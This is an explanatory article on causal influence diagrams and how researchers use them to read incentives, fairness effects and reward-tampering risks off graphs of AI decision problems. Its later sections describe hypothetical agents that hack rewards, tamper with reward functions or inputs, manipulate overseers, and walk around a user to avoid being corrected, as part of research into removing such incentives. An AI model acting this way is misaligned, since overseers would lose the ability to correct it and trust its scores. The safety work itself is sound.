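# Causal incentive analysis and causal influence diagrams at DeepMind and beyond

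## What is a causal influence diagram?

A causal influence diagram, or CID, is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the relevant variables, and its arrows show which affect which. Some nodes describe the world, some the choices an agent makes, and some the score the agent is trying to raise. In 2019 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began using these diagrams to work out what a machine-learning system could gain by observing or changing the things around it. They call this potential gain an incentive. The method combines two older fields, the theory of causal models and decision analysis.

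### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), uses the example of a lawn with a sprinkler. Rain makes the grass green, and so does the sprinkler. A sensor tends to keep the sprinkler off in wet weather, so rain affects the sprinkler too. The causal graph has three nodes (rain, sprinkler and grass), with arrows from rain to sprinkler, from rain to grass, and from sprinkler to grass. The arrows in a causal graph may never form a loop. Each node can be given a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes, called its parents. With these tables, the graph becomes a model that can be used to compute the probability of any combination of events.

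An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding its normal causes. Suppose that rain falls on 30% of days, and that the sprinkler runs on 10% of rainy days and 60% of dry ones. The sprinkler then runs on 45 days in every 100, and only three of those are rainy, so a neighbour who sees it running can infer that the chance of rain is under 7%. If the neighbour switches the sprinkler on, the fact that it is running is no longer evidence about the weather, and the chance of rain is 30%. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework the DeepMind researchers adopted, writes this intervention as do(sprinkler = on). To work out its effects, one deletes the arrows into the sprinkler, fixes the sprinkler's value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

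A clean intervention changes one variable and affects others only through that variable. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* gives the example of a person who receives a large sum of money and knows it is stolen. The gift makes the person wealthy, but for most people, knowing the money is stolen also affects their happiness directly, so it would be a mistake to treat the result as the effect of wealth on happiness.

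A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Probability tables are not enough to evaluate such claims. Pearl's structural causal models replace each table with a function that determines a variable's value from its parents and one background variable, which represents all the influences on it that the graph leaves out. All the randomness in the model comes from these background variables.

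Suppose grass turns green exactly when it gets water and the soil is good, and 80% of lawns have good soil. Yesterday was dry, the sprinkler ran, and this lawn was green. To find out whether it would have been green if rain had fallen and the sprinkler had stayed off, we first infer from the green grass that the soil is good. We then change rain and sprinkler in the model and recompute the grass with the same soil. The lawn would certainly have been green. If we had not observed the lawn, the probability would have been 80%.

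### From decision trees to causal diagrams

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the practice of using probabilities to advise people on hard choices. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard, Matheson and colleagues, 2006) dates their first use to 1973, when analysts modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to put a value on the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. The usual tool was the decision tree, which branches at every choice and every uncertain event, but the region had far too many scenarios for one. An influence diagram needs only one node for each variable, however many values the variable can take. The team had wanted smaller trees with fewer probabilities to estimate, and found that the diagrams also made it easier for analysts, experts and policy makers to talk to each other. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson,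 2005), the reprint of a 1984 paper, presents their main advantage as being that computers can process them and people with little technical training can read them.

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch at Stanford then extended the diagrams to several agents in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001). In their running example, Alice wants to build a patio, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks her view of the ocean, so she considers poisoning it. Bob can see whether the tree is getting sick but not whether Alice poisoned it, and he may pay for a tree doctor. When Alice decides about the patio, she knows whether a doctor came but cannot see how healthy the tree is. Each person has their own decision and utility nodes, and the arrows into a decision show exactly what that person knows when making it. For a row of landowners who each decide what to build along a new road,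 the diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the game tree grows exponentially.

In these diagrams, an arrow between two facts about the world means only that the probability of one depends on the other. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of game theory and Pearl's theory of causation. That seems generous, because their 2001 paper builds on Pearl's earlier work on probabilistic networks and does not deal with interventions. Heckerman and Shachter had already argued in the 1990s that ordinary influence diagrams represent causes inadequately, and had proposed a stricter kind, called canonical form, that they could match to Pearl's models.

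*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021, from DeepMind researchers and co-authors) argues that even the stricter kind of diagram is too weak, because it supports counterfactual questions only about things the decision can affect. Some of the questions in the paper require changing something upstream of the decision. For example, to ask whether a university's admissions model would have predicted a different grade for an applicant of another race, one has to change the applicant's race and follow the effects forward to the prediction. The paper therefore requires every arrow in the diagram to be causal, which is why these diagrams are called "causal influence diagrams".

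Decision analysts draw these diagrams to help people choose well, but Everitt and his co-authors use them to predict how a system will behave after training has pushed it towards a high score.

### The definition

Formally, a CID is a directed acyclic graph (arrows, no loops) whose nodes are of three kinds:

- Chance nodes are the facts about the world that the agent does not choose. *Agent Incentives* calls them structure nodes.
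- Decision nodes are the agent's choices.
- Utility nodes are the numbers whose sum the agent is trying to make as large as possible.

The 2021 definition does not allow arrows to leave a utility node. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) allowed them because a ban makes some situations awkward to draw, such as Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

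An arrow's meaning depends on where it ends. An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent observes that variable before it chooses. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its utility. The right recommendation depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot measure. It receives only a step count from a fitness tracker. So the diagram has an arrow from activity to step count and an information link from step count to the recommendation, but none from activity to the recommendation. Activity and the recommendation both have arrows to fitness. Giving the system direct access to the user's activity would add an information link from activity to the recommendation.

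A policy is a rule that gives the agent's choice, or the probability of each choice, for every combination of things it may observe. In symbols it is π(d | pa), the chance of decision d given the observed values pa. Once the policy and the probabilities in the rest of the model are in place, each outcome has a probability, and the expected utility of the policy is the average total score:

V(π) = E[ΣU | π]

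An optimal policy is one that makes V(π) as large as possible. There can be several.

The graph alone shows which variables could affect which others and what the agent observes, but it does not specify any numbers, so many different models fit the same graph. This is useful when a designer knows how the parts of a system connect but not how strongly. However, the graph is only as good as the designer's knowledge of those connections, and a missing arrow can hide an effect worth worrying about.

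Computing counterfactuals requires functions that determine the variables' values, which a structural causal influence model provides. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduced this model as a hybrid of influence diagrams and Pearl's models. The statistician Philip Dawid had described an informal forerunner in 2002. The model consists of a CID in which every variable has finitely many values, a background variable for each node, a function for each chance and utility node that determines its value from its parents and its background variable, and a probability distribution under which the background variables are independent. Decision nodes have no function until the agent adopts a policy, which then serves as the missing function. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, so Pearl's definitions of intervention and counterfactual apply without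 change.

### A recommender, a reader and a click

The small example in *Agent Incentives* has three nodes. The decision node is a recommender system's choice to show a political or apolitical post, the chance node is the reader's opinion, and the utility node is the click. An arrow runs from post to opinion, because what people read affects what they think, and arrows run from both post and opinion to click. No arrow points into the decision, so the recommender chooses without observing anything. A fuller version adds the reader's initial opinions and the system's model of those opinions, which is what the system observes.

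Some invented numbers show what the diagram is for. Suppose a political post hardens the reader's opinion with probability 0.5 and an apolitical one with probability 0.1. A reader with a hardened opinion clicks on a political post 80% of the time and on an apolitical one 30% of the time. For a reader with a mild opinion the figures are 30% and 40%. The expected click rate is then

- political post: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55
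- apolitical post: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.39

and the optimal policy is to show politics. Now ask a stranger question, of a type that causal theorists call a nested counterfactual. How often would the reader click on the political post if their opinion were the one they would have had after an apolitical post? The answer is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. So 20 of the 55 percentage points come by way of the change in the reader's opinion. Moreover 0.35 is less than 0.39. With the reader's opinion held where an apolitical post would leave it, the apolitical post would be the better choice, and the recommender has reason to show politics only because politics changes the reader.

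Nobody told this system to change anyone's mind. Its designers asked for clicks, and the route through the reader's opinion came with the environment.

### The worry behind the work

Effects of this kind are often harmless. Everitt, Ortega and their co-authors open the 2019 paper with the video game Pong, where a system that learns to win has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, which is just good play. Problems arise when the system has an incentive to influence people or the means by which they control it.

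Much of the concern is about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the ones that led to higher scores more likely. The score is called the reward, and designers intend the system to receive it for doing what they want. Reward hacking is getting a high reward through a flaw in how the reward works, without doing what the designers meant. For example, a cleaning robot that is scored on how much dirt is visible could cover its own camera. The 2019 paper raises the more drastic possibility that a reinforcement learning agent takes direct control of its reward mechanism. *Agent Incentives* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective, or the human overseeing it, to obtain reward.

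In a diagram, these cases look much like the recommender. The overseer's judgement, or the code that computes the reward, takes the place of the reader's opinion, and a path again leads from the system's decision to its score through something the designers wanted left alone. This similarity is the diagrams' main attraction for people who work on AI safety, since a single method might cover both a feed that polarises its readers today and a far more capable system that deceives its supervisors later. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues discuss both kinds of risk in *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. They mention existing complaints about manipulative social media algorithms, and they treat agents with the wrong goals as a distinct danger, because accumulating influence over the world helps with many different goals.

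The first papers date from 2019. By 2023, when Ryan Carey and colleagues gave their tutorial, the researchers were working together as the Causal Incentives Working Group. Its members included Carey, of Oxford, and Tom Everitt, of Google DeepMind. Work on the models continues in 2026. Sebastian Benthall, whom the 2023 tutorial lists as a member, and Alan Lujan have extended structural causal influence models to economic problems, such as how much a household should save.

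## How is an incentive read off a diagram?

Even without numbers, a causal influence diagram is good for ruling things out. If no chain of arrows runs from a system's decision through its overseer to its score, for example, the system cannot gain anything by influencing the overseer. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into precise tests for four concepts, each of which answers a question about one variable in the diagram:

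- Value of information: would the agent score higher if it could observe the variable before deciding?
- Value of control: would it score higher if it could set the variable?
- Response incentive: does every optimal policy make the decision depend causally on the variable?
- Instrumental control incentive: can the decision change the agent's utility by way of the variable?

The first two come from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard introduced value of information in 1966 and Ross Shachter introduced value of control in 1986. All four tests are for diagrams with a single decision. A classifier qualifies because it makes one decision per case, and choosing a complete policy for a reinforcement learning agent can also count as one decision.

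### Sound and complete

Each concept has a definition, which applies to a model (the diagram together with its functions and probabilities), and a graphical criterion, which applies to the diagram alone. Two properties connect the criterion to the definition.

A criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that diagram has that incentive. It is complete if, whenever it doesn't rule out an incentive, at least one model with that diagram has it. Everitt and colleagues prove that all four criteria are sound and complete.

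Completeness means that when the criterion allows an incentive, at least one model with that diagram has it, though not necessarily every model or even most. Suppose that a recommender's posts change readers' opinions and that opinions can affect clicks. The criterion allows an incentive to change opinions, but if readers with strong and mild opinions in a particular population click equally often, the system gains nothing from changing anyone's opinion. So a negative result rules out the incentive, as long as the arrows are right, while a positive result is a reason to check the numbers. Everitt and colleagues therefore write that a diagram "admits" an incentive and that a model has one.

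### When one variable is evidence about another

Three of the four criteria depend on whether a variable carries information about the agent's utility beyond what the agent already observes. Verma and Pearl's d-separation (1988) is a test for this. The first step is to find the paths between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Each node in the middle of a path then fits one of three patterns.

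In a chain, the arrows run the same way through the middle node. The 2019 draft by Everitt and colleagues adds to the calorie recommender an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone, which gives the chain activity → step count → distance estimate. The estimate is evidence about how active the user is, but not to someone who already knows the step count, because observing the middle node blocks the path.

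In a fork, the middle node is a common cause, as in step count ← activity → fitness. Step count is evidence about fitness because active people tend to walk more and be fitter. Anyone who knows the user's activity learns nothing more about fitness from the step count, so observing the middle node blocks a fork as well.

A collider is a common effect, and observing it opens the path instead of blocking it. Burglars and earthquakes can both set off an alarm, so the path is burglar → alarm ← earthquake. Normally, news of an earthquake is no evidence about burglars. But if you know the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake would explain the alarm. Observing one of the alarm's effects, such as a call from the security company, also opens the path.

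Two variables are d-separated, given a set of observed variables, if that set blocks every path between them. They are then independent, given those observations, in every model with that graph. If any path stays open, they are dependent in at least one such model.

### Value of information

Take a variable X that does not lie downstream of the decision D. (An agent cannot observe the consequences of a choice before making it, and an arrow from a consequence back to the decision would create a loop.) Let V*(X → D) be the best expected utility when the agent observes X, and V*(X ↛ D) the best when it does not. Then X has value of information if

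V*(X → D) > V*(X ↛ D).

The criterion is that X must be d-connected, meaning not d-separated, to some utility node downstream of D, given the decision and all the agent's other observations. In symbols, with Pa for the variables the agent observes and U_D for the utility nodes that the decision can affect:

X ⊥̸ U_D | (Pa ∪ {D}) \ {X}

In the calorie example, activity passes because it affects fitness directly. The step count also passes, because activity affects both it and fitness, and the system cannot observe activity. The distance estimate fails because its only path to fitness goes through the step count.

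Soundness is easier to prove than completeness. If X is d-separated from the relevant utility nodes, the expected utility of each choice does not depend on X, so learning X cannot change which choice is best.

Completeness is harder to prove, because a variable can be evidence about utility without helping the agent choose. If rain spoils a picnic equally in every park, the forecast helps you predict how much you will enjoy the day but doesn't help you pick a park. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof in 1999 but overlooked this distinction. Everitt and colleagues fix the proof by constructing, for any diagram with an open path, a model in which the agent needs X to choose optimally.

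The simplest such model is a fair coin. The agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise, so it earns 1 if it observes the coin and 0.5 on average if it does not. When the open path passes through a collider, the model works like a coded message and its key. Let S and T each be +1 or −1 at random. The agent observes S and the product S × T, chooses D = +1 or −1, and earns T × D. Multiplying the two observations gives T, so the agent can earn 1 every time. Without S, the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever T is, so the agent earns 0 on average.

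The same criterion identifies observations that the agent has but does not need. An observation is requisite if it passes the criterion and nonrequisite if it fails. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram, and it does not lower the expected utility the agent can achieve. Any optimal policy can be changed so that it always acts as if the nonrequisite observations had some fixed, possible value. Because those observations carry no extra information about utility, the new policy achieves the same expected utility. Some optimal policy therefore ignores them, though others may not.

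### Response incentives and fairness

A policy responds to X if an intervention on X can change the agent's decision. Formally, D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and ε, where D(ε) is the decision when the background variables have the values ε, and D_x(ε) is the decision in the same circumstances after setting X to x. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The definition requires this of every optimal policy because some may react to something irrelevant without doing worse.

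The criterion is a directed path from X to D in the minimal reduction. If there is no such path, a change in X cannot affect the decision under an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations, so at least one optimal policy does not respond to X. If there is a path, there is a version of the coded-message model in which every optimal policy must respond to X. In this version, X normally equals 1 and multiplies one of the signals. Setting X to 0 erases that signal, so a policy that still acted as before could not be using information it needs.

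The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The predictor receives each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is its accuracy. In this hypothetical population, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences their education, and their education influences their grade. Gender has no effect on grades.

High school is a requisite observation and gender is not, so the minimal reduction removes the link from gender to the predicted grade but keeps the path race → high school → predicted grade. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

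This matters for a standard called counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A predictor meets it if, for people with given features and a given value a of the sensitive attribute, the prediction would have had the same distribution had the attribute been a′ instead:

Pr(D_a′ = d | pa, a) = Pr(D = d | pa, a)

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this condition exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Kusner's own graphical test is broader. It flags any attribute upstream of the decision, here both race and gender, because a badly made predictor could use either. The response incentive criterion identifies the attributes for which optimizing accuracy can itself make the predictor unfair.

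The paper's remedy is to withhold the high school from the predictor. In this small example, that leaves only gender, which has no bearing on grades, so the predictor can do no better than give everyone the same prediction. Real systems have more inputs, but their designers would still need to weigh the loss of accuracy.

Checking only for value of information would have missed the problem. In the original design, race has no value of information, because it doesn't improve the grade prediction once the applicant's school is known. But the predictor still responds to race through the school. After the redesign, race has value of information but no response incentive, so the predictor would use race if it were given an input correlated with race.

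Response incentives are sometimes desirable. A system with a shutdown button ought to have one towards the button.

### Fair labels, unfair predictions

A model can make unfair predictions even when its training labels are fair. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) use the same diagrams to analyse how this happens. They treat the predictor as the decision and its training loss as the utility. They measure introduced unfairness as the size of the gap between two groups' average predictions minus the size of the gap between their average training labels.

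Their first example is a hiring test. Among male applicants, 80% have mathematics degrees and 20% have statistics degrees, and among female applicants the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass the test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. A predictor that sees only the degree and is trained to minimise squared error outputs 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, which reproduces the gap exactly. If it is instead trained to make as many correct pass-or-fail predictions as possible, it predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which widens the predicted gap between men and women to 60 points.

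For an arbitrary loss, the diagram admits this effect if and only if some requisite feature is d-connected to the sensitive attribute, a condition that is easy to meet. For squared error and other losses that make it optimal to output the expected label, the sensitive attribute must also have value of information that the predictor lacks.

The second example shows how this happens. Equal numbers of men and women, half of each with high musical aptitude, take one test early in a music course and another at the end. The final test is fair, and 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of the others pass it. The early test is biased, because all high-aptitude men pass it but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5% of both men and women pass it. A predictor that sees only the early result gives students who passed the early test a 0.905 probability of passing the final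 one, and those who failed it about 0.1. Women's average prediction is therefore about 4 percentage points below men's, although both groups pass the final test at the same rate.

Adding gender as an input closes the gap on average, because the predictor can then correct for the bias in the early test. This contradicts the intuition that a model is fairest when it knows nothing about gender. Scores rise to 0.14 for women who failed the early test but drop slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, for women who passed it, and Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that the women who passed might reasonably object. The remedy also fails if the university uses a threshold to turn the scores into a yes or no, because the predictions are then all-or-nothing, as in the hiring example.

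In a third example, reviewers value mathematics and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. With the same 80–20 split as before, a predictor trained on their scores and given only the degree predicts 5.6 for mathematics and 4.4 for statistics. The overall gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so the predictor looks fairer than the reviewers. But the entire remaining gap runs through the degree, which had no effect on the reviewers' scores. An auditor who considered the route through the degree legitimate would therefore approve the predictor.

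Ashurst and colleagues also checked how often an effect that a diagram admits occurs. They generated 1,000 models for each of the two types of loss, using random six-node diagrams that met their criteria and random probabilities. An introduced gap of more than 0.01 appeared in 20% of the models when the loss counted right and wrong answers, and in 16% when the loss made it optimal to output the expected label. Random models are a poor guide to real data, but these figures suggest that a diagram can admit an effect even when most models that fit it show little or none of it. The criteria also assume an optimal predictor, and a trained one may be far from optimal.

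### Value of control

For value of control, imagine replacing the function that determines X with any other function g of the same inputs, and letting the agent choose g along with its policy. X has value of control if this raises the best expected utility:

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U_g]

The criterion for an incentive to control X is a directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction. Without such a path, changing X does not affect the utility of a policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. If the path avoids the decision, controlling X could improve the agent's utility directly. If the path runs through the decision, controlling X would give the agent better information. In the calorie example, controlling activity could improve utility directly, while a more informative step counter would allow better recommendations. Controlling the distance estimate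 offers neither benefit because the reduction has removed its only link.

A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. In the fuller recommender diagram, every variable except the decision has value of control, including the opinions readers held before they saw any post. The system would get more clicks if it could choose those opinions, but its decisions cannot change them.

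### Instrumental control incentives

The fourth concept adds the missing condition. Let d be an alternative decision and X_d the value that X would have taken under it. The nested counterfactual U_{X_d} is the utility when the agent makes its usual decision but X takes the value X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, for an agent that has observed pa, if for every optimal policy π*

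E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

for some alternative d. In words, if the agent's decision could affect X independently of everything else it affects, the choice would still matter to its score.

The criterion, the simplest of the four, is a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node. There is no need to remove nonrequisite observations first, because a path that leaves the decision can never return to it. The path is necessary because X_d equals X if no path leads from D to X, and changing X does not affect utility if no path leads from X to a utility node. To prove completeness, we can take any path D → … → X → … → U and let every variable on it copy the one before. The optimal decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under the decision 0, the utility is 0.

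Here is the recommender again with invented numbers, chosen so that only one route leads to a click. All readers start with mild opinions. A mild reader clicks with probability 0.3 and a strongly opinionated one with probability 0.6, whichever post they see. A neutral post leaves opinions as they were, and a provocative post gives half of the mild readers strong opinions. The expected click rates are

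- provocative post: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45
- neutral post: 0.30

The optimal policy is to choose the provocative post. If its readers kept the mild opinions that the neutral post would have left them with, the click rate would be 0.30. The whole gain of 0.15 therefore comes from the post's effect on readers' opinions, which meets the definition.

The incentive disappears if each post is scored on the clicks it would get from readers who still held their original opinions, instead of on actual clicks. Both posts then score 0.30. In the diagram, the reader's changed opinion no longer has an arrow to the score, so the incentive would be absent with any other numbers. Everitt and colleagues propose essentially this redesign, using a separately trained model that predicts clicks. They add that the model must predict what the original reader would do, for instance by learning from posts offered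 one at a time, or the effects of earlier posts will affect the score again. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still has reason to show people things they like. Later papers in the programme develop this redesign into training methods.

The redesign removes the reason to provoke readers but doesn't penalize provocation. With both posts at 0.30, showing either is optimal, even though the provocative one would harden the opinions of half the readers. The definition deliberately excludes such side effects. There is no instrumental control incentive on a variable that has no influence on utility, even if every optimal policy affects it.

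The concept is also broad because a difference in either direction satisfies the definition. For example, if a post gains many clicks directly but loses a few by irritating people, there is an instrumental control incentive on irritation, even though the system would do better without causing any. Everitt and colleagues note that Kleiman-Weiner and co-authors proposed a narrower notion of intention in 2015, limited to the variables that determine what an optimal policy does, but consider its definition not properly formalised.

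Nor does the diagram reveal how strong an incentive is. A gain of 0.15 and a gain of 0.0001 produce the same arrows.

The last three concepts also need the arrows to be causal, as the working group's definition requires. If Y causes X, a diagram redrawn with X causing Y can still give the same probability to every combination of events under every policy, so ordinary decision analysis accepts either version. But an agent that observes X can have a response incentive on Y only in the original diagram, because in the redrawn one changing Y does not affect X. Value of information is the same in both.

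### What changed from the earlier drafts

*Agent Incentives* replaced two drafts, and readers of the older literature will meet different names. The 2019 draft by Everitt and colleagues had only two concepts. It called value of information an observation incentive and value of control an intervention incentive. These labels suggested more than the definitions delivered. As Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, with no way of bringing it about, and a pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even with the altitude sensors irreparably broken. (Their draft now has the title *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*.)

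They added the two concepts that take feasibility into account, the response incentive and what they called a control incentive. In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, and the utility is students' test performance. Attendance has a control incentive because the decision affects it and it affects performance. The number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive because the lecturer knows it and it affects attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance. The lecturer would benefit from knowing about it or preventing it but can do neither before deciding, so it has both of the 2019 incentives and neither of the new ones. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, which the lecturer has read, have none of the four incentives.

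The 2021 paper merged the drafts, restored the 2019 concepts' older names from decision analysis, and renamed the control incentive an instrumental control incentive. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) counts five concepts in the published paper because it lists materiality separately. An observation is material if losing it would lower the agent's best score.

### Several decisions

Agents in reinforcement learning act many times, and treating the whole policy as one decision hides what each step contributes. The value of information criterion can be extended to multiple decisions by deleting nonrequisite information links from the diagram one at a time. Deleting one link can make another nonrequisite, so the process continues until no nonrequisite links remain. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that this method is sound, meaning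 that if the link from X to a decision is deleted, X has no value for that decision. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt settled an open question in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) by proving that every surviving link could be valuable.

The difficulty is that a later decision can make up for an earlier one. Suppose the agent earns 1 when its final decision matches a coin. The first decision could observe the coin and pass its value on, but if the final decision also observes the coin, the agent can earn 1 whatever the first decision does. The coin model therefore doesn't show that the first decision needs its observation.

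The solution is to add a second puzzle whose answer reveals the first decision. Suppose there are two hidden random bits, and the first decision determines which one the agent sees before the later decision. At the later decision, the agent must name a position and the bit at that position, and it earns one point if the bit is right. It can be certain of that point only by naming the position it saw, which reveals the first decision. It earns a second point if the named position matches the coin, so it can be sure of both points only if it observed the coin before making the first decision. For longer chains of decisions, the proof needs a tree of puzzles, one for each information link involved, and van Merwijk and colleagues first transform the diagram so that the puzzles do not interfere with each other.

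The theorem requires the diagram to be soluble, meaning that the decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each one does not depend on which rules the earlier ones followed. An agent that remembers all its past observations and choices always satisfies this, and some forgetful agents do too. The theorem also does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions, where the deletion procedure keeps links that turn out to be worthless. An agent can settle on a best first move in advance, so it does not need to check later what the move was.

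Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the result to a model in which a human suggests an action at every step and an AI system chooses what to do. The link from the human's suggestion to the system's choice remains after the deletions, so the suggestion can have value of information. This formalises an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from the orders it receives. PyCID, an open-source library for these diagrams, includes an implementation. Their paper leaves the other three concepts for future work, so it has no corresponding theorem on what an agent with several decisions has reason to control.

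## Can the diagrams show how to remove a harmful incentive?

A designer can remove an instrumental control incentive by breaking the chain of arrows that runs from the agent's decision, through the variable in question, to the score. But most of the arrows represent facts about the world that a designer cannot change, such as the effect of posts on the people who read them. The designer does control the score that training maximises. From 2019 onwards, researchers at DeepMind worked out several ways to change the score so that a dangerous variable no longer lies on a path to it. Each has a drawback and rests on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

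### Tampering with the reward

In reinforcement learning, something has to produce the reward. Usually this is a program that computes a number from sensor data, and often people can correct the program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent gains by interfering with this process, and they separate two cases:

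- Reward function tampering changes the program itself or the feedback that trains it. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score.
- Input tampering leaves the program alone and feeds it false information. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination.

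An agent that exploits a badly chosen reward without touching the process does neither.

At each time step, the diagram for reward function tampering has a state S, an action A, a reward R and a node Θ for the current reward function. The designers intend the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ is dangerous because it lets the agent earn more by changing the reward function.

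The running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each Θ is +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the settings. Each setting also has a square of its own, and stepping on that square flips its sign. The best plan for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is to make both settings +1 and then collect everything.

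Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one remedy in 2007. At step k, the agent evaluates all future states with its current reward function, so its objective becomes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps t. This deletes the arrows from later reward functions to the agent's current score, but a longer path can remain. The reward function at step 2 determines how the agent will act at step 2, and that action affects states the agent cares about now, through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. An agent that plans for this has reason to protect its current reward function. In the grid, it walks around the user to avoid correction and keeps collecting rocks.

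Everitt and colleagues close this path with an idea that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used to make agents safe to interrupt. The agent plans as if its present reward function will govern all its future actions, even though it won't. It then has no reason to avoid the user, whose square lies on its way to the goal area, and it ends up collecting diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage, so the choice between the two designs depends on whether accidents or blocked corrections are more dangerous.

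Both designs need certain arrows to be absent. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, for example, the agent might gain by rewriting it to look more cooperative. The score for a state must also depend on that state alone, not on what the settings will be by then. If the agent plans for changes to its reward function, that function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it just to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems may not fully meet these conditions.

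A different remedy lets the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. The agent treats the intended reward function as unknown and beyond its influence, and treats what the user says and does as evidence about it. Its only reason to influence the user's feedback is then to make that feedback more informative. In the grid, this agent visits the user as soon as possible. The incentive to get information can itself cause harm, since an agent might forcefully interrogate a user to find out what they want. The designer also has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn that relationship from data. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss valid corrections.

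The agent could instead maximise the reward function that the user would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent's real actions cannot change what would have happened under that policy. This avoids specifying how feedback relates to wishes, but the agent has to predict a counterfactual, which can take a lot of computation. It may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

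Modeling input tampering requires another node in the diagram, which represents the relationship between the state of the world and what the reward program observes. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The reward program counts the diamonds that appear to be in the goal area, so the agent gets the most reward by covering its view with these pictures and facing the goal.

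One solution is to base the reward on the complete history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function that rewards only following that policy rules out tampering. This proves that a solution exists but has little practical use, because a designer who could write such a reward could program the policy directly. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that learns to predict what it will see has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are, even while fakes cover its lens. But someone has to be able to interpret the estimate. One version of the agent's predictive model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and the next version as (0.1, 0.9), which would reverse what the reward encourages. The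 agent may then have reason to preserve its predictive model, unless it plans as if the model will not change.

All these results come from reasoning about diagrams and idealised agents in grids. The paper leaves testing with trained agents as a next step. It also doesn't address how to choose a good reward function.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents in a setting where tampering was possible. Their method begins with approval, a score a supervisor gives an action after judging its overall consequences. Because the supervisor has already considered the future, training can maximise the approval for each action separately, without adding up later scores. The agent then gains nothing by creating future opportunities to tamper, but it can still gain by taking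 an action that immediately corrupts the record of its own approval.

Decoupled approval removes this link. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

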